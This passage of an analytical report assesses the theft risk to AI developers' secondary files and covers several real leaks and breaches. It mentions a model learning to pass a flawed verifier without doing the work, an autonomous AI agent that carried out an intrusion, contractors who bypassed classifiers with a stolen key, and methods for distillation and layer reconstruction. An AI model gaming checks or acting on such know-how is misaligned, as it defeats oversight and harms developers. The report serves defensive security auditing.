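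A thief who has preference data doesn't need a reward model, because some methods train a language model directly on the comparisons. These methods are also prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits them too.

### How much preference data is enough

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the gain depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In simplified form, the largest possible gain is about

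σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(pM))

M is the number of comparisons, and K is the allowed drift, measured as KL divergence. σ is how much answer quality varies, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. More drift helps only until K reaches log(pM). Beyond that, the data can't support further optimization, and the model risks learning the reward model's mistakes.

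The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. With p set to 1, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 11%. To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, while a straight line explained 57.1%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. The pattern also held when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

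The experiments selected or reweighted answers a model had already written rather than training the model, and another model supplied the labels. If the rule also holds for human data, a thief who copied a tenth of a developer's comparisons would get most of their value, and splitting the collection across several systems would protect it less than it seems to. A free dataset a tenth the size would also be a close substitute, but only if it covered the same subjects at the same quality.

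### Verifiers, rubrics and graders that write

A reward model's single score comes without an explanation, and many tasks can be graded in better ways. A verifier program may compare a mathematical answer with a stored one, run tests on code, or check that a reply avoids the letter "u" as the user asked.

When no program can judge an answer, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A language model scores the answer on each criterion, and a rule combines the scores. A rubric for a tax question might give 5 points for the right rate, 3 for mentioning an exception and 2 for plain language, so an otherwise good answer that misses the exception would get 7 out of 10. A generative reward model writes a critique of the answers before it picks one.

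An ordinary chat model can do this job fairly well. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.5-27B, an open general-purpose model, as a judge on Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 test, where it scored 81.1. Its score rose to 85.0 when they gave it a package of rubrics, checklists, checking tools and instructions on when to use each, but fell to 77.7 when they pasted such resources straight into the prompt.

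A thief who took a folder of rubrics without the procedure for using them might therefore gain nothing. The method for turning scores into a reward also matters. In *MatrixReward* (2026), the best method averaged 63.0 across four writing and chat benchmarks, while a common method that scores each answer separately averaged 56.1. But both papers describe their procedures openly, so a competent AI company could probably work out a good enough way to use stolen rubrics.

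A training environment combines tasks, a place to attempt them and a verifier that checks the results. The place might be a copy of a software project, a mock online shop or a set of office files. Building an environment takes engineers and often subject specialists. If the verifier is poorly designed, a model can learn to pass its checks without doing the work.

Some environments use a language model to judge whether the agent succeeded. *OSReward* (2026) compares 27 such judges on records of agents using computers. Each judge is given the task and what the agent did, and returns a verdict of success or failure and a short reason. The most accurate was Claude Opus 4.8, which any Anthropic customer could use at the time.

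### What each would let a thief replicate

A reward model can only rank the base model's own attempts, so it gives the base model no knowledge it lacks. If the base model never produces a working proof, the reward model has no working proof to select. If reinforcement learning does create new ability, which is disputed, that ability would come from practice and not from the contents of the reward model.

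A stolen reward model may not work well as a training signal. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests beforehand. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all raised that average to roughly 60, so beyond a modest standard, a better reward model made little difference. Several of the highest-scoring reward models did worse, and often failed to improve Tulu at all, because they had started from a different model than Tulu had. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model instead of using the model itself.

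This helps the defender, because a developer's reward model probably descends from the developer's own models, while a thief's base is usually an open-weight model from another family. The mismatch disappears if the thief has also stolen the developer's base model, which is a reason to store the reward model and base model separately. However, the evidence covers only small models and one training method, and a company with enough engineers might find a way around the problem.

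Using a reward model to pick the best of several finished answers is more forgiving. Across 113 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the picked answers. A thief could use a stolen reward model this way to select training examples for any base model.

Preference data, rubrics and environments are more portable because any model can train on the text and programs they contain. They aren't perfectly portable, since Malik and colleagues also saw results drop when the questions behind a reward model's training data differed from those used in reinforcement learning. This problem affects environments least, because the model in training makes fresh attempts and the verifier checks the outcome. Environments stay useful across several generations of models, until a model solves nearly all the tasks.

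| Stolen file | Work it replaces | Use with an unrelated base | Nearest legal substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Grading answers that no program can check | Unreliable for training, better for picking answers | An open reward model |
| Preference data | Collecting and cleaning comparisons | Good, if the questions are similar | Public comparisons, relabelled by a language model |
| Rubrics | Specialists' decisions about what a good answer contains | Good, with a suitable grader | Rubrics written by a language model |
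| Verifier programs | Writing and debugging checks | Good | Public code and answer checkers |
| Environments | Building tasks, simulated systems and checks | Good | Open environments, mostly for common skills |

Some of these files also contain dangerous material. Preference data for safety training can include harmful answers, saved as the rejected half of a pair, and a rubric for testing biological knowledge may describe the correct answer to a dangerous question. An auditor should assess the contents of such files as well as their value for training.

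### What the work costs

Nathan Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs from $1 to more than $10, and one by a language model less than a cent. *RRC* (2026) trains reward models on HelpSteer3, a dataset of 40,500 labelled comparisons with feedback written by people. At Lambert's prices for human comparisons, that many labels would cost about $40,000 to $400,000. A million would cost $1 million to $10 million, at most 2.5% of the $400 million that the hypothetical competitor described earlier needs to match the flagship. Comparisons by medical or legal specialists could cost much more.

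Environments appear to be a far larger expense. The Information reported in September 2025 that leaders at Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. A competitor wouldn't have to rebuild everything that money buys, but if rebuilding the useful part would cost $100 million, a stolen copy would be worth 25% as much as the flagship in the example.

### How close the open substitutes come

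RewardBench 2 has 1,865 questions in six subjects. In most of them, the grader must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25. The table combines results from Malik and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

| Grader | How a competitor can get it | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B with the package of written resources | Download | 85.0 |
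| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters (Llama) | Download | 84.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B alone | Download | 81.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Paid account | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Paid account | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion parameters (Qwen) | Download | 61.3 |

An open reward model with 8 billion parameters was better at grading than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, two of the leading closed models at the time. Both date from 2025, and newer closed models would probably score higher.

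The value of preference data seems to lie in the work of checking it. Liu and colleagues started with 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Over eight rounds, people checked labels under strict rules, and language models used those labels as examples to judge similar pairs, which produced about a million comparisons. Automatic filters then extended the process to the rest and left 26 million for training. The original comparisons were free, so the expensive part was finding out which ones to trust. A thief who took a developer's cleaned dataset would skip that work.

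RM-Bench tests whether a grader can ignore differences of style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists an RM-Bench score of 96.0 for a version of the same reward model trained on the larger set, and scores between 64.7 and 72.2 for five older open reward models.

High benchmark scores don't prove that open reward models can replace a frontier developer's own. Liu and colleagues found that once a model scored above about 80 on the original RewardBench, further gains didn't reliably lead to better results on other tests. Of the top 20 models on that benchmark, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. Older-style open reward models are also poor at judging whether an answer follows detailed instructions. On a test of this skill, Chen and colleagues report a rank correlation with the correct order of 0.133 for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and 0.513 for Google's Gemini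 3 Flash, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Leaving ties aside, these models ordered about 57% and 76% of pairs correctly. Qwen3.5-27B with a package of instruction-following resources reached 0.524, so an open substitute exists for this task too, though it is a different model from Skywork.

Frontier developers don't publish scores for their internal reward models, and these benchmarks mostly test single replies instead of work that takes an agent hours. The gap between internal and open reward models could be wide on long tasks. For ordinary conversation, a stolen reward model probably adds little over an open one. In the earlier invented example, the reward model was worth 15% of the flagship's value. If the competitor could instead adapt an open one for $10 million with equally good results, the stolen file would save it no more than $10 million, and the reward model's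 share would fall to 2.5% or less.

### Renting a grader through an account

A competitor can also use the flagship model as a grader. In the distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, DeepSeek's requests included grading tasks with rubrics, which in Anthropic's words "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". DeepSeek therefore got part of what a stolen reward model would have provided, and Claude was probably a more capable grader than a small reward model.

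Anthropic didn't say how many of DeepSeek's 150,000 or more exchanges were grading requests. If a third were, and each compared two answers, DeepSeek would have collected more comparisons than HelpSteer3 contains, enough to train a usable reward model. If DeepSeek instead used Claude to grade answers during training, it would have gone through that many requests quickly, because a run that makes 16 attempts at each of 10,000 questions needs 160,000 grades.

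Anthropic also wrote that companies run such campaigns partly to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. A competitor with an account can thus avoid some of the work of building environments, but it still has to supply the other parts, a simulated system and a working check.

A stolen reward model still has some advantages over an account. Its holder works unobserved, as the holder of a stolen distilled model does, and can grade any number of answers cheaply. Anthropic says that large numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at one narrow ability are a hallmark of distillation, and bulk grading through an account fits that description. The stolen model's grades may also follow the developer's own standards more closely than the public model's grades do.

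### Exposure through contractors

Developers can keep weights on a few closely watched systems, but preference data is harder to contain because people make it by reading and judging answers. Developers give much of this work to outside companies, whose staff see the questions, the answers and the instructions for judging them. Those instructions describe what the developer considers a good answer, so they are useful to a rival even without the resulting labels.

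Carelessness has exposed such material before. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI, a large labelling company, had let anyone with the link open its project documents for Meta, Google and xAI, some of which were marked confidential.

A more serious case followed in March 2026. Attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source library, and used it to reach Mercor, a data company valued at $10 billion that works for several AI developers. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the breach may have exposed clients' training methods along with personal data. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reports that Mercor confirmed the attack had affected it. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. A class action covers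 more than 40,000 people.

The loss of training methods is possible but not established. The case does show how a shared supplier concentrates risk, since one intrusion could reveal the plans of several competing developers. Material might also pass between clients without an intrusion. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling* describes a separate complaint that Mercor trained clients' models on material that may have belonged to other companies. Mercor strongly disputes the claims in these lawsuits.

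Anthropic's disclosure about its human-feedback platforms, described earlier, concerned disabled safeguards. About 50,000 people who had permission to use the platforms did so without biological classifiers or logs. An auditor shouldn't count this as a theft, since the disclosure doesn't describe anyone using the gap to take weights, reward models or preference data.

A developer's control over its contractors can be weak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that outside vendors vetted the contractors, and that many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for. Most of the contractors could hold open conversations with the models instead of just rating fixed answers. Anthropic's finding of no misuse rests on a search by Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 conversations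 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing, and staff read the remaining 62.

The 133 million exchanges on those platforms are also about eight times the total Anthropic counted across the three distillation campaigns. There is no public evidence that anyone collected them to train a rival model, but access on that scale would be valuable for that purpose.

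In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors did exceed their permission. They exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model, and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The Next Web reports that nobody took weights or reached customer data. Mowshowitz thinks distillation was by far the greatest worry, so it makes sense to monitor contractors' accounts for bulk extraction as closely as customers'.

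## Where the files are kept and which have leaked

Many people hold a developer's model files or run the machines that store them, and some of them work for other companies. Most contractors use the models through an interface and never hold a file. The table lists the copies, starting at the training cluster and moving outwards.

| Location | Files that usually reach it | Who can read them | Public evidence |
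|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster and its backups | Checkpoints, reward models, verifiers, unreleased models | Training engineers, system administrators, sometimes a cloud company's staff | Detailed reports from open developers, little from closed ones |
| Research and evaluation systems | Snapshots, helpful-only versions, adapters, preference data | Researchers and evaluators | Brief descriptions in system cards |
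| Staff machines | Small models, adapters and data, sometimes full weights | The employee, and anyone who breaks into the machine | One expert's remark from May 2025 |
| Partner clouds and hosting companies | Finished models, quantized copies, draft models, customers' fine-tuned versions | Administrators at the developer and the host | Breaches in October 2026 |
| Customers' own servers | Models that a developer licenses or shares by agreement | The customer's staff | Leaks in 2023 and 2024 |
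| Consumer devices | Small distilled models at about 4 bits, adapters, draft models | Anyone who owns the device | Extracted models that anyone can download |

### Inside the developer

The training cluster holds the widest range of files, and backups add a second location. The K2 team, for example, scheduled copies of completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud, which has a different set of administrators. Closed companies don't say how many people can read the files on such systems. Some of RAND's experts wanted the number cut to the low tens, which suggests that it was higher at many companies in 2024.

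Staff machines are harder to monitor than a cluster. Lisa Thiergart, the speaker in *Security*, said on May 30, 2025 that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' hardware and laptops. She expected them to scale this back until weights stayed inside data centers. She co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry that is trying to make SL5 achievable, so she is well placed to know. But she named no company and didn't say whether she meant flagship weights or smaller models, and practice may have changed since.

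File size is little obstacle to copying a model. The 4-bit build of the largest K2 model would fit on an ordinary laptop's disk, although the laptop couldn't run it at a useful speed. A researcher would probably find a smaller model from the same family, an adapter or a sample of preference data more useful than the largest model. A rule that mentions only "model weights" may not cover all of these.

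### Keys that open private models

An employee's machine can also expose models it doesn't store. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported on May 1 that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published an API key on GitHub. The key gave access to at least 60 private and fine-tuned models. Their names suggest they included an unreleased version of Grok, a development model and a filter for tweets, and some had apparently been trained on SpaceX or Tesla data.

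The security firm GitGuardian had warned the employee on March 2, but the key still worked on April 30. In July, KrebsOnSecurity reported a similar mistake by an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, whose key gave access to more than four dozen xAI models.

In both cases, someone with the key could send questions to the models and collect the answers, but couldn't copy the weights or keep using the models once xAI cancelled the key. The access might have been valuable for distilling the unreleased models, and answers from the specialized ones might have revealed details of their training data. There is no public evidence that anyone used it this way. The more general problem is that a single employee's key gave access to public, experimental and company-specific models.

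News reports often call this kind of access a leak. Fortune (2026) used the word in April for outsiders' access to Anthropic's Mythos, which was then open to about 40 companies. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told the magazine that thousands of people at those companies could probably reach it. The access Fortune reported may be the contractor incident described earlier, which came to light the same month, so an auditor should check before counting them as two incidents.

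### Partner clouds and hosting companies

Developers and their customers often run models on machines that belong to someone else. Fireworks AI, a Californian company with more than 10,000 customers, runs open-weight models for other businesses and lets them train their own versions. It suffered two intrusions in October 2026.

*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes how the breaches happened. In the first, which Fireworks discovered on October 6, someone misused the company's internal credentials. On October 23, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, they used the provider to reach those machines and ran an unauthorized job, which exposed more customer data.

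In its first notice, on October 9, Fireworks reported no sign that the intruder had reached model data, according to Yang Liang's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), an article for the Chinese technology site DoNews. A month later, the company said that a limited set of accounts had lost control of "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Yang describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights. Press accounts differ on which intrusion reached them.

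Fireworks didn't say whose models they were. The company mainly hosts open-weight models, so they were probably customers' partly trained versions of these. If so, they were far from flagship models, and most of their value lay in the customers' data and training rather than in the underlying model. A customer training its own best model there would have had much more to lose.

The intruders may have been after computing power rather than weights. Fireworks linked its breaches to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal credentials, use them to run language models and resell the access. Greig reports that Google's incident responders have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day. A thief who breaks in for computing power can still take a checkpoint if it is stored on the same machines. Yang writes that Fireworks has since moved some training jobs to an isolated environment and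 temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading certain datasets themselves.

Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, had an intrusion in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the attack from start to finish and gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with public models and reported no theft of private ones, but was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data.

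### LLaMA and Miqu

Two well-known leaks happened after developers gave files to outsiders. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to approved researchers. Within days, someone posted them on the message board 4chan for anyone to download. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, the download contained the entire family.

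The largest LLaMA model was a flagship, since it was Meta's most capable finished language model at full precision. But OpenAI's best models were stronger, and LLaMA had no post-training to make it a useful assistant. Meta didn't deny the leak, and told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). Meta also asked websites to remove copies. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote in a U.S. Senate letter (2023) that the model was still available to anyone three months later. They argued that Meta should have expected this, and asked whether it had considered giving researchers an interface instead of the files.

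Meta's paper on LLaMA reports about 1 million processor-hours to train the largest model. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the computing would have cost roughly $2 million, not counting staff or failed experiments. The smaller models were valuable too. The paper reports that the 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3, which is 13 times larger, on most benchmarks. The leaked files lost most of their advantage in July 2023, when Meta published the better Llama 2 under terms that allowed most commercial use. The senators' letter lists automated conversations on Tinder among its examples of misuse.

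Miqu was a secondary artifact, a quantized and watermarked copy of an old Mistral model. An anonymous user posted the 70-billion-parameter copy under that name on Hugging Face on about January 28, 2024. According to VentureBeat, Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI, soon explained that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mistral had built the original model by retraining Llama 2 and had finished the pretraining about four months before the leak.

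Miqu was an old, compressed copy, but it could still compete with the best free models. The Decoder reported that it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most early community tests. In some, it also beat Mistral Medium, a newer model that Mistral sold only as a service. For someone who wanted to run a capable model privately, Miqu was therefore a little better than what they could download legally. It was less useful to a company, which had no licence to use it.

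Mensch didn't say whether the watermark helped identify the customer. He seemed untroubled by the loss, and suggested on the model's Hugging Face page that whoever posted it might consider giving credit.

### Models on consumer devices

A developer that puts a model on phones or laptops gives a copy to every owner, and some owners will look for the file. Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, examined 46,753 popular Android apps and found 1,468 that used machine learning on the device. Of these, 41% didn't protect their models at all, and the researchers used fairly simple methods to extract models from 66% of the apps that did. Most of the models in the study were small ones for tasks such as recognizing faces or reading bank cards, and developers may protect language models better.

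At least one model derived from a frontier model has leaked this way. Google's 2023 technical report on Gemini describes two versions of Gemini Nano, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters, which Google distilled from larger Gemini models and stored at 4 bits per parameter. In 2024, Google began testing Nano in desktop Chrome, and users soon copied the weights and posted them online.

The copies were worth little to a competitor, because Google and others had already published free models of similar size. Google also could not reasonably have expected to keep the contents secret after sending the file to many machines outside its control. A developer should put a model on consumer devices only if it would accept the model being published.

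### Whether secondary copies leak more often

The cases above give limited support to the assumption, sometimes made in security discussions, that secondary copies leak more often than flagship models because companies guard them less carefully.

| Case | Did weights get out? | Flagship? | Where the intruder or leaker found the file or key |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Yes | Yes, along with smaller siblings | Approved researchers' copies, probably |
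| Miqu, 2024 | Yes | No | A customer |
| Gemini Nano, 2024 | Yes | No | Users' computers |
| xAI keys, 2025 | No, only access | No weights involved | Public code |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | None reported | No weights involved | A hosting company's own systems |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Apparently, for a few customers | Probably not | A hosting company or its cloud provider |

Three of the four weight leaks involved secondary artifacts. If these four were a random sample, the true share of leaks involving such artifacts could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

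Secondary files far outnumber flagships, so even a reliable figure of three in four leaks wouldn't show that companies protect them badly. The K2 release contains more than 400 secondary files for one flagship. At that ratio, if every file were equally likely to leak, flagships would account for about one leak in 400. If they accounted for one in four, an individual flagship would be more likely to leak than an individual secondary file. That comparison is also unfair, since files on one system often leak together and Meta chose to share its flagship.

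These cases are also far from a random sample. The public learned about LLaMA, Miqu and Gemini Nano because someone posted the files, and about Fireworks because the company notified its customers. A state that stole flagship weights would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might never notice. None of these cases involves flagship weights from Anthropic or OpenAI, but that is weak evidence that nobody has stolen any.

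The evidence suggests that files tend to leak from places the developer doesn't control. All four leaked sets of weights, including a flagship and a 4-bit copy, got out through researchers, customers, users or a hosting company. Secret thefts from developers' own clusters could change this conclusion. Still, an auditor can learn more about a file's exposure from a list of the outside organizations that hold it than from its rank in the model family.

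### Running a whole model in protected hardware

Some customers, such as hospitals, can't send their data to a developer and want to run its model themselves. Confidential computing is meant to let them do so without being able to copy the weights. The processor keeps the model encrypted in memory and works on it only inside a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The processor signs a measurement of the software it has loaded. The developer's server checks that signature and sends the key that decrypts the weights only if the software is an approved version.

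In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) consider that enclosing a whole large model in a protected area of hardware takes too much computing power. That was true of older protected areas, which had little memory and no access to graphics processors, but newer hardware has mostly removed the problem. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that confidential computing on NVIDIA's H100 graphics processors slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and the largest models hardly at all.

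Physical access remains a weakness, because the customer owns the machine. TEE.fail, an attack published by academic researchers in 2025, recovered secret keys from protected areas in Intel and AMD server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Confidential computing makes theft by a customer's ordinary employees much harder, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to prevent theft by the customer itself or by a state that can reach the server room.

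### Protecting only some layers

A cheaper approach is to enclose only a few layers and leave the rest readable, which also lets customers fine-tune the readable layers. But an attacker can use those layers and the model's answers to train a replacement for the enclosed ones.

Huang and colleagues measured this risk on five open models with 1.3 billion to 70 billion parameters. In their tests, the attacker knows the architecture, has every unprotected layer and can query the complete model. The attacker replaces the missing layers with random weights, then trains on about 51,000 questions paired with the complete model's answers. The table gives the rebuilt model's score as a share of the original's, averaged over sixteen benchmarks.

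| Model | Last layer protected | A few early layers protected | Whole model protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 77.9% | 21.9% | 22.8% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 86.5% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 73.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | 88.9% | 23.9% | 22.4% |

Protecting only the last layer barely hindered the attacker. For the largest model, the rebuilt copy kept 97% of the original's MMLU score and 80% of its score on school-level word problems, but only 40% of its score on questions from web searches. With ten times as many training examples, the average share kept for the 7-billion-parameter Llama rose from 86.5% to 96.9%.

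Early layers gave far better protection, though they made up only 2.5% to 6.3% of each model. An error there distorts the input to every later layer, while an error in the last layer affects only the final step. The 22% to 26% that remained came almost entirely from multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns points. The rebuilt models scored close to zero in mathematics, programming and trivia. Ten times as much data raised the smaller Llama's average by only half a point.

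Huang and colleagues support this with a proof that errors in sufficiently early layers can't be repaired, but the proof assumes an infinitely deep and much simplified network. In practice, the boundary varies between models. Protecting any one of the first 14 or so layers worked for the 7-billion-parameter Llama, while for Phi-2 only the very first layers did. For a still smaller model, protecting the middle layers worked best.

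The experiments also provide little evidence about what a determined thief could do. Even the largest attack used only 500,000 examples, far less data than the 94 billion tokens used to repair the pruned Llama 3.1 model described earlier. A company that had 97.5% of a flagship's weights could afford a much longer attempt. The comparison with full protection is also too favourable, because it assumes an attacker who starts from random weights, while a real one would start from the best open-weight model. Until someone tests early-layer protection on a current model against an attacker with a far larger training budget, a developer should treat the exposed part as if it were the complete model.

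The withheld layers also need protection wherever else the developer keeps them. For a 70-billion-parameter model, 2.5% of the weights at 16 bits take up only 3.5 gigabytes. That file is worth nearly as much as the whole flagship model to someone who already has the rest, and an egress limit designed to stop transfers of terabytes would let it through.

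## What company policies, standards and laws require

Most published rules on protecting AI models refer to "model weights" or "model parameters" without listing the files these terms include. Read literally, the terms cover checkpoints and 4-bit copies, which consist of weights, but not preference data or verifier programs. A reward model also has weights, but the rules may not be intended to cover it. Many rules also apply only to models whose capabilities or training compute exceed a threshold.

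### Anthropic's two security standards

Anthropic assigns its models to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the first use of ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. ASL-2 is meant to stop "most opportunistic attackers". ASL-3 is meant to protect weights from most attackers, including organized criminals, terrorist groups and corporate espionage teams. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but couldn't rule out that the model would give people with basic scientific training significant help with weapons of mass destruction.

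The ASL-3 report names model weights as the asset to protect. Making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons takes many steps, and someone running stolen weights could ask for help with each one. A wider security program covers other intellectual property and customer data, but the report only mentions that program and doesn't describe it, so outsiders can't tell which rules apply to preference data or verifiers.

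Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes an explicitly non-binding plan from October 2024, which proposed several clearance levels, separate permissions for sensitive assets such as training techniques and settings, and compartments based on the type of asset. Staff would monitor access to "high value IP" as well as weights. The plan shows that the security team was already thinking about more than one kind of file.

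Anthropic's ASL-2 standard covers copies of model weights more explicitly than its higher ASL-3 standard. ASL-2 calls for strict protocols to regulate copies on company networks and allows weights to be stored only on approved, restricted systems, while ASL-3 calls for Anthropic to minimize and monitor access to weights. Anthropic built its ASL-3 measures on top of the ASL-2 ones, so the rule on copies presumably still applies to ASL-3 models. Neither standard mentions checkpoints, distilled models or reward models.

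### Different levels within one family

The level depends on what a model can do, so two models from the same generation can have different protection. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic confirms that it doesn't require ASL-3 for Haiku 4.5, and lists the other kinds of model it serves:

| Kind of model | What the inventory states | ASL stated? |
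|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Major commercial models | Yes, ASL-3 |
| Older commercial models | Less capable than Opus 4.6 | Only that some need ASL-3 |
| Claude Gov | The most capable version is based on Sonnet 4.5 | No |
| Other fine-tuned models, some made by customers | The most capable base is Haiku 4.5 | No |
| Internal models | Some produce training data or preference scores for reinforcement learning | No |
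| Small deployed models | Some detect and prevent misuse | No |

The inventory includes models that produce preference scores, which is the closest it comes to listing reward models. According to the inventory, no internal model was more capable than Opus 4.6, though some could be nearly as capable. It covers only models that Anthropic runs for customers or staff, so it leaves out stored checkpoints and datasets.

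According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for offensive hacking, although hacking drove many of the changes in the August report. Anthropic assesses cyber offense in another document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's law and which also describes how it protects weights. An auditor who reads only the better-known policy could therefore overlook a model whose main danger is hacking.

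### Distillation in the policy

Anthropic's lower security standard once included a commitment to protect ASL-2 models from distillation attacks. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company removed this commitment in October 2024, reasoning that those models hadn't reached potentially harmful capability thresholds. It still considered distillation a concern for more capable models.

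*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* treats distillation as a separate risk. It defines a successful distillation attack as one in which someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts that clearly improve another model at coding, hacking or biology. Anthropic summarizes its models' private reasoning before customers see it. For Fable 5, it also has Haiku 4.5 paraphrase much of the text the model writes between tool uses. To test these defenses, Anthropic fine-tuned base models on real transcripts. The defenses clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed.

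These defenses limit what a customer can learn from the flagship model's answers, but they don't protect the files of the developer's own distilled models. Those models fall under whichever ASL the developer assigns them.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July 8. Earlier editions set out specific lists of controls for each level. The company now considers such lists too rigid for future models, and prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue about its security. It also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry:

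| What AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommended security for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons of that kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more uses | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
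| Automate AI research | Ambitious security research, and logs of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, plus protection from malicious insiders with full access |

Anthropic writes that it can't commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally, because less careful developers would then set the pace of AI development. Its firm plan is therefore ASL-3, which doesn't cover attacks by state programs that specifically target the company. That leaves it well short of SL4, which is designed with state attackers in mind.

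ASL-3 also does not cover theft by employees who have persistent access to the systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Until May 14, 2025, the only insiders it excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic widened the exclusion that day and released its first ASL-3 model later that month. It argued that the weapons threat depends on many people reaching an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. It also thought too few employees were able to steal a model to change the risk much.

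Theft is a bigger problem than that argument implies. One employee can give everyone an unguarded model by posting a file online, much as a single leak did with LLaMA. The argument also leaves out commercial value, since a rival needs only one copy of a checkpoint. The excluded group may matter most for secondary artifacts, because researchers use these files every day.

### Ten controls, and which files they protect

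In the February report, Anthropic lists ten notable controls for weights. How well they protect a secondary artifact depends on what triggers them:

| What the control depends on | Controls |
|---|---|
| The file's size | Limits on how fast data can leave |
| The developer's having labelled the file as sensitive | Approval by a second employee; a ban on writing weights to storage outside the secure perimeter |
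| The person, device or network | Approved software only; hardware security keys; approved devices; hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts; separated networks; central monitoring; rejection of requests from unapproved locations |

The first control does little to protect small files such as adapters. The two controls in the second row would work for a file of any size, but only if the file is classified correctly. A reward model stored as "research data" might not be covered by either. The other seven controls protect whatever is on the secured systems, including preference data, so where a developer stores a file may matter more than how the file is labeled.

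*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also lists ten controls. Anthropic writes that it redacted caveats on six of them but does not identify which six. It also writes that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet defend against the most capable states.

Mowshowitz argues that ASL-3 is no longer good enough, particularly for Model 2, whose theft he thinks would be extremely bad. Readers can't tell from the public list whether he is right about the actual level of protection, because a redacted caveat might be a minor exception or a serious gap. But he is right about the stated aim, which hadn't risen since May 2025 even though the company's models had become much more capable.

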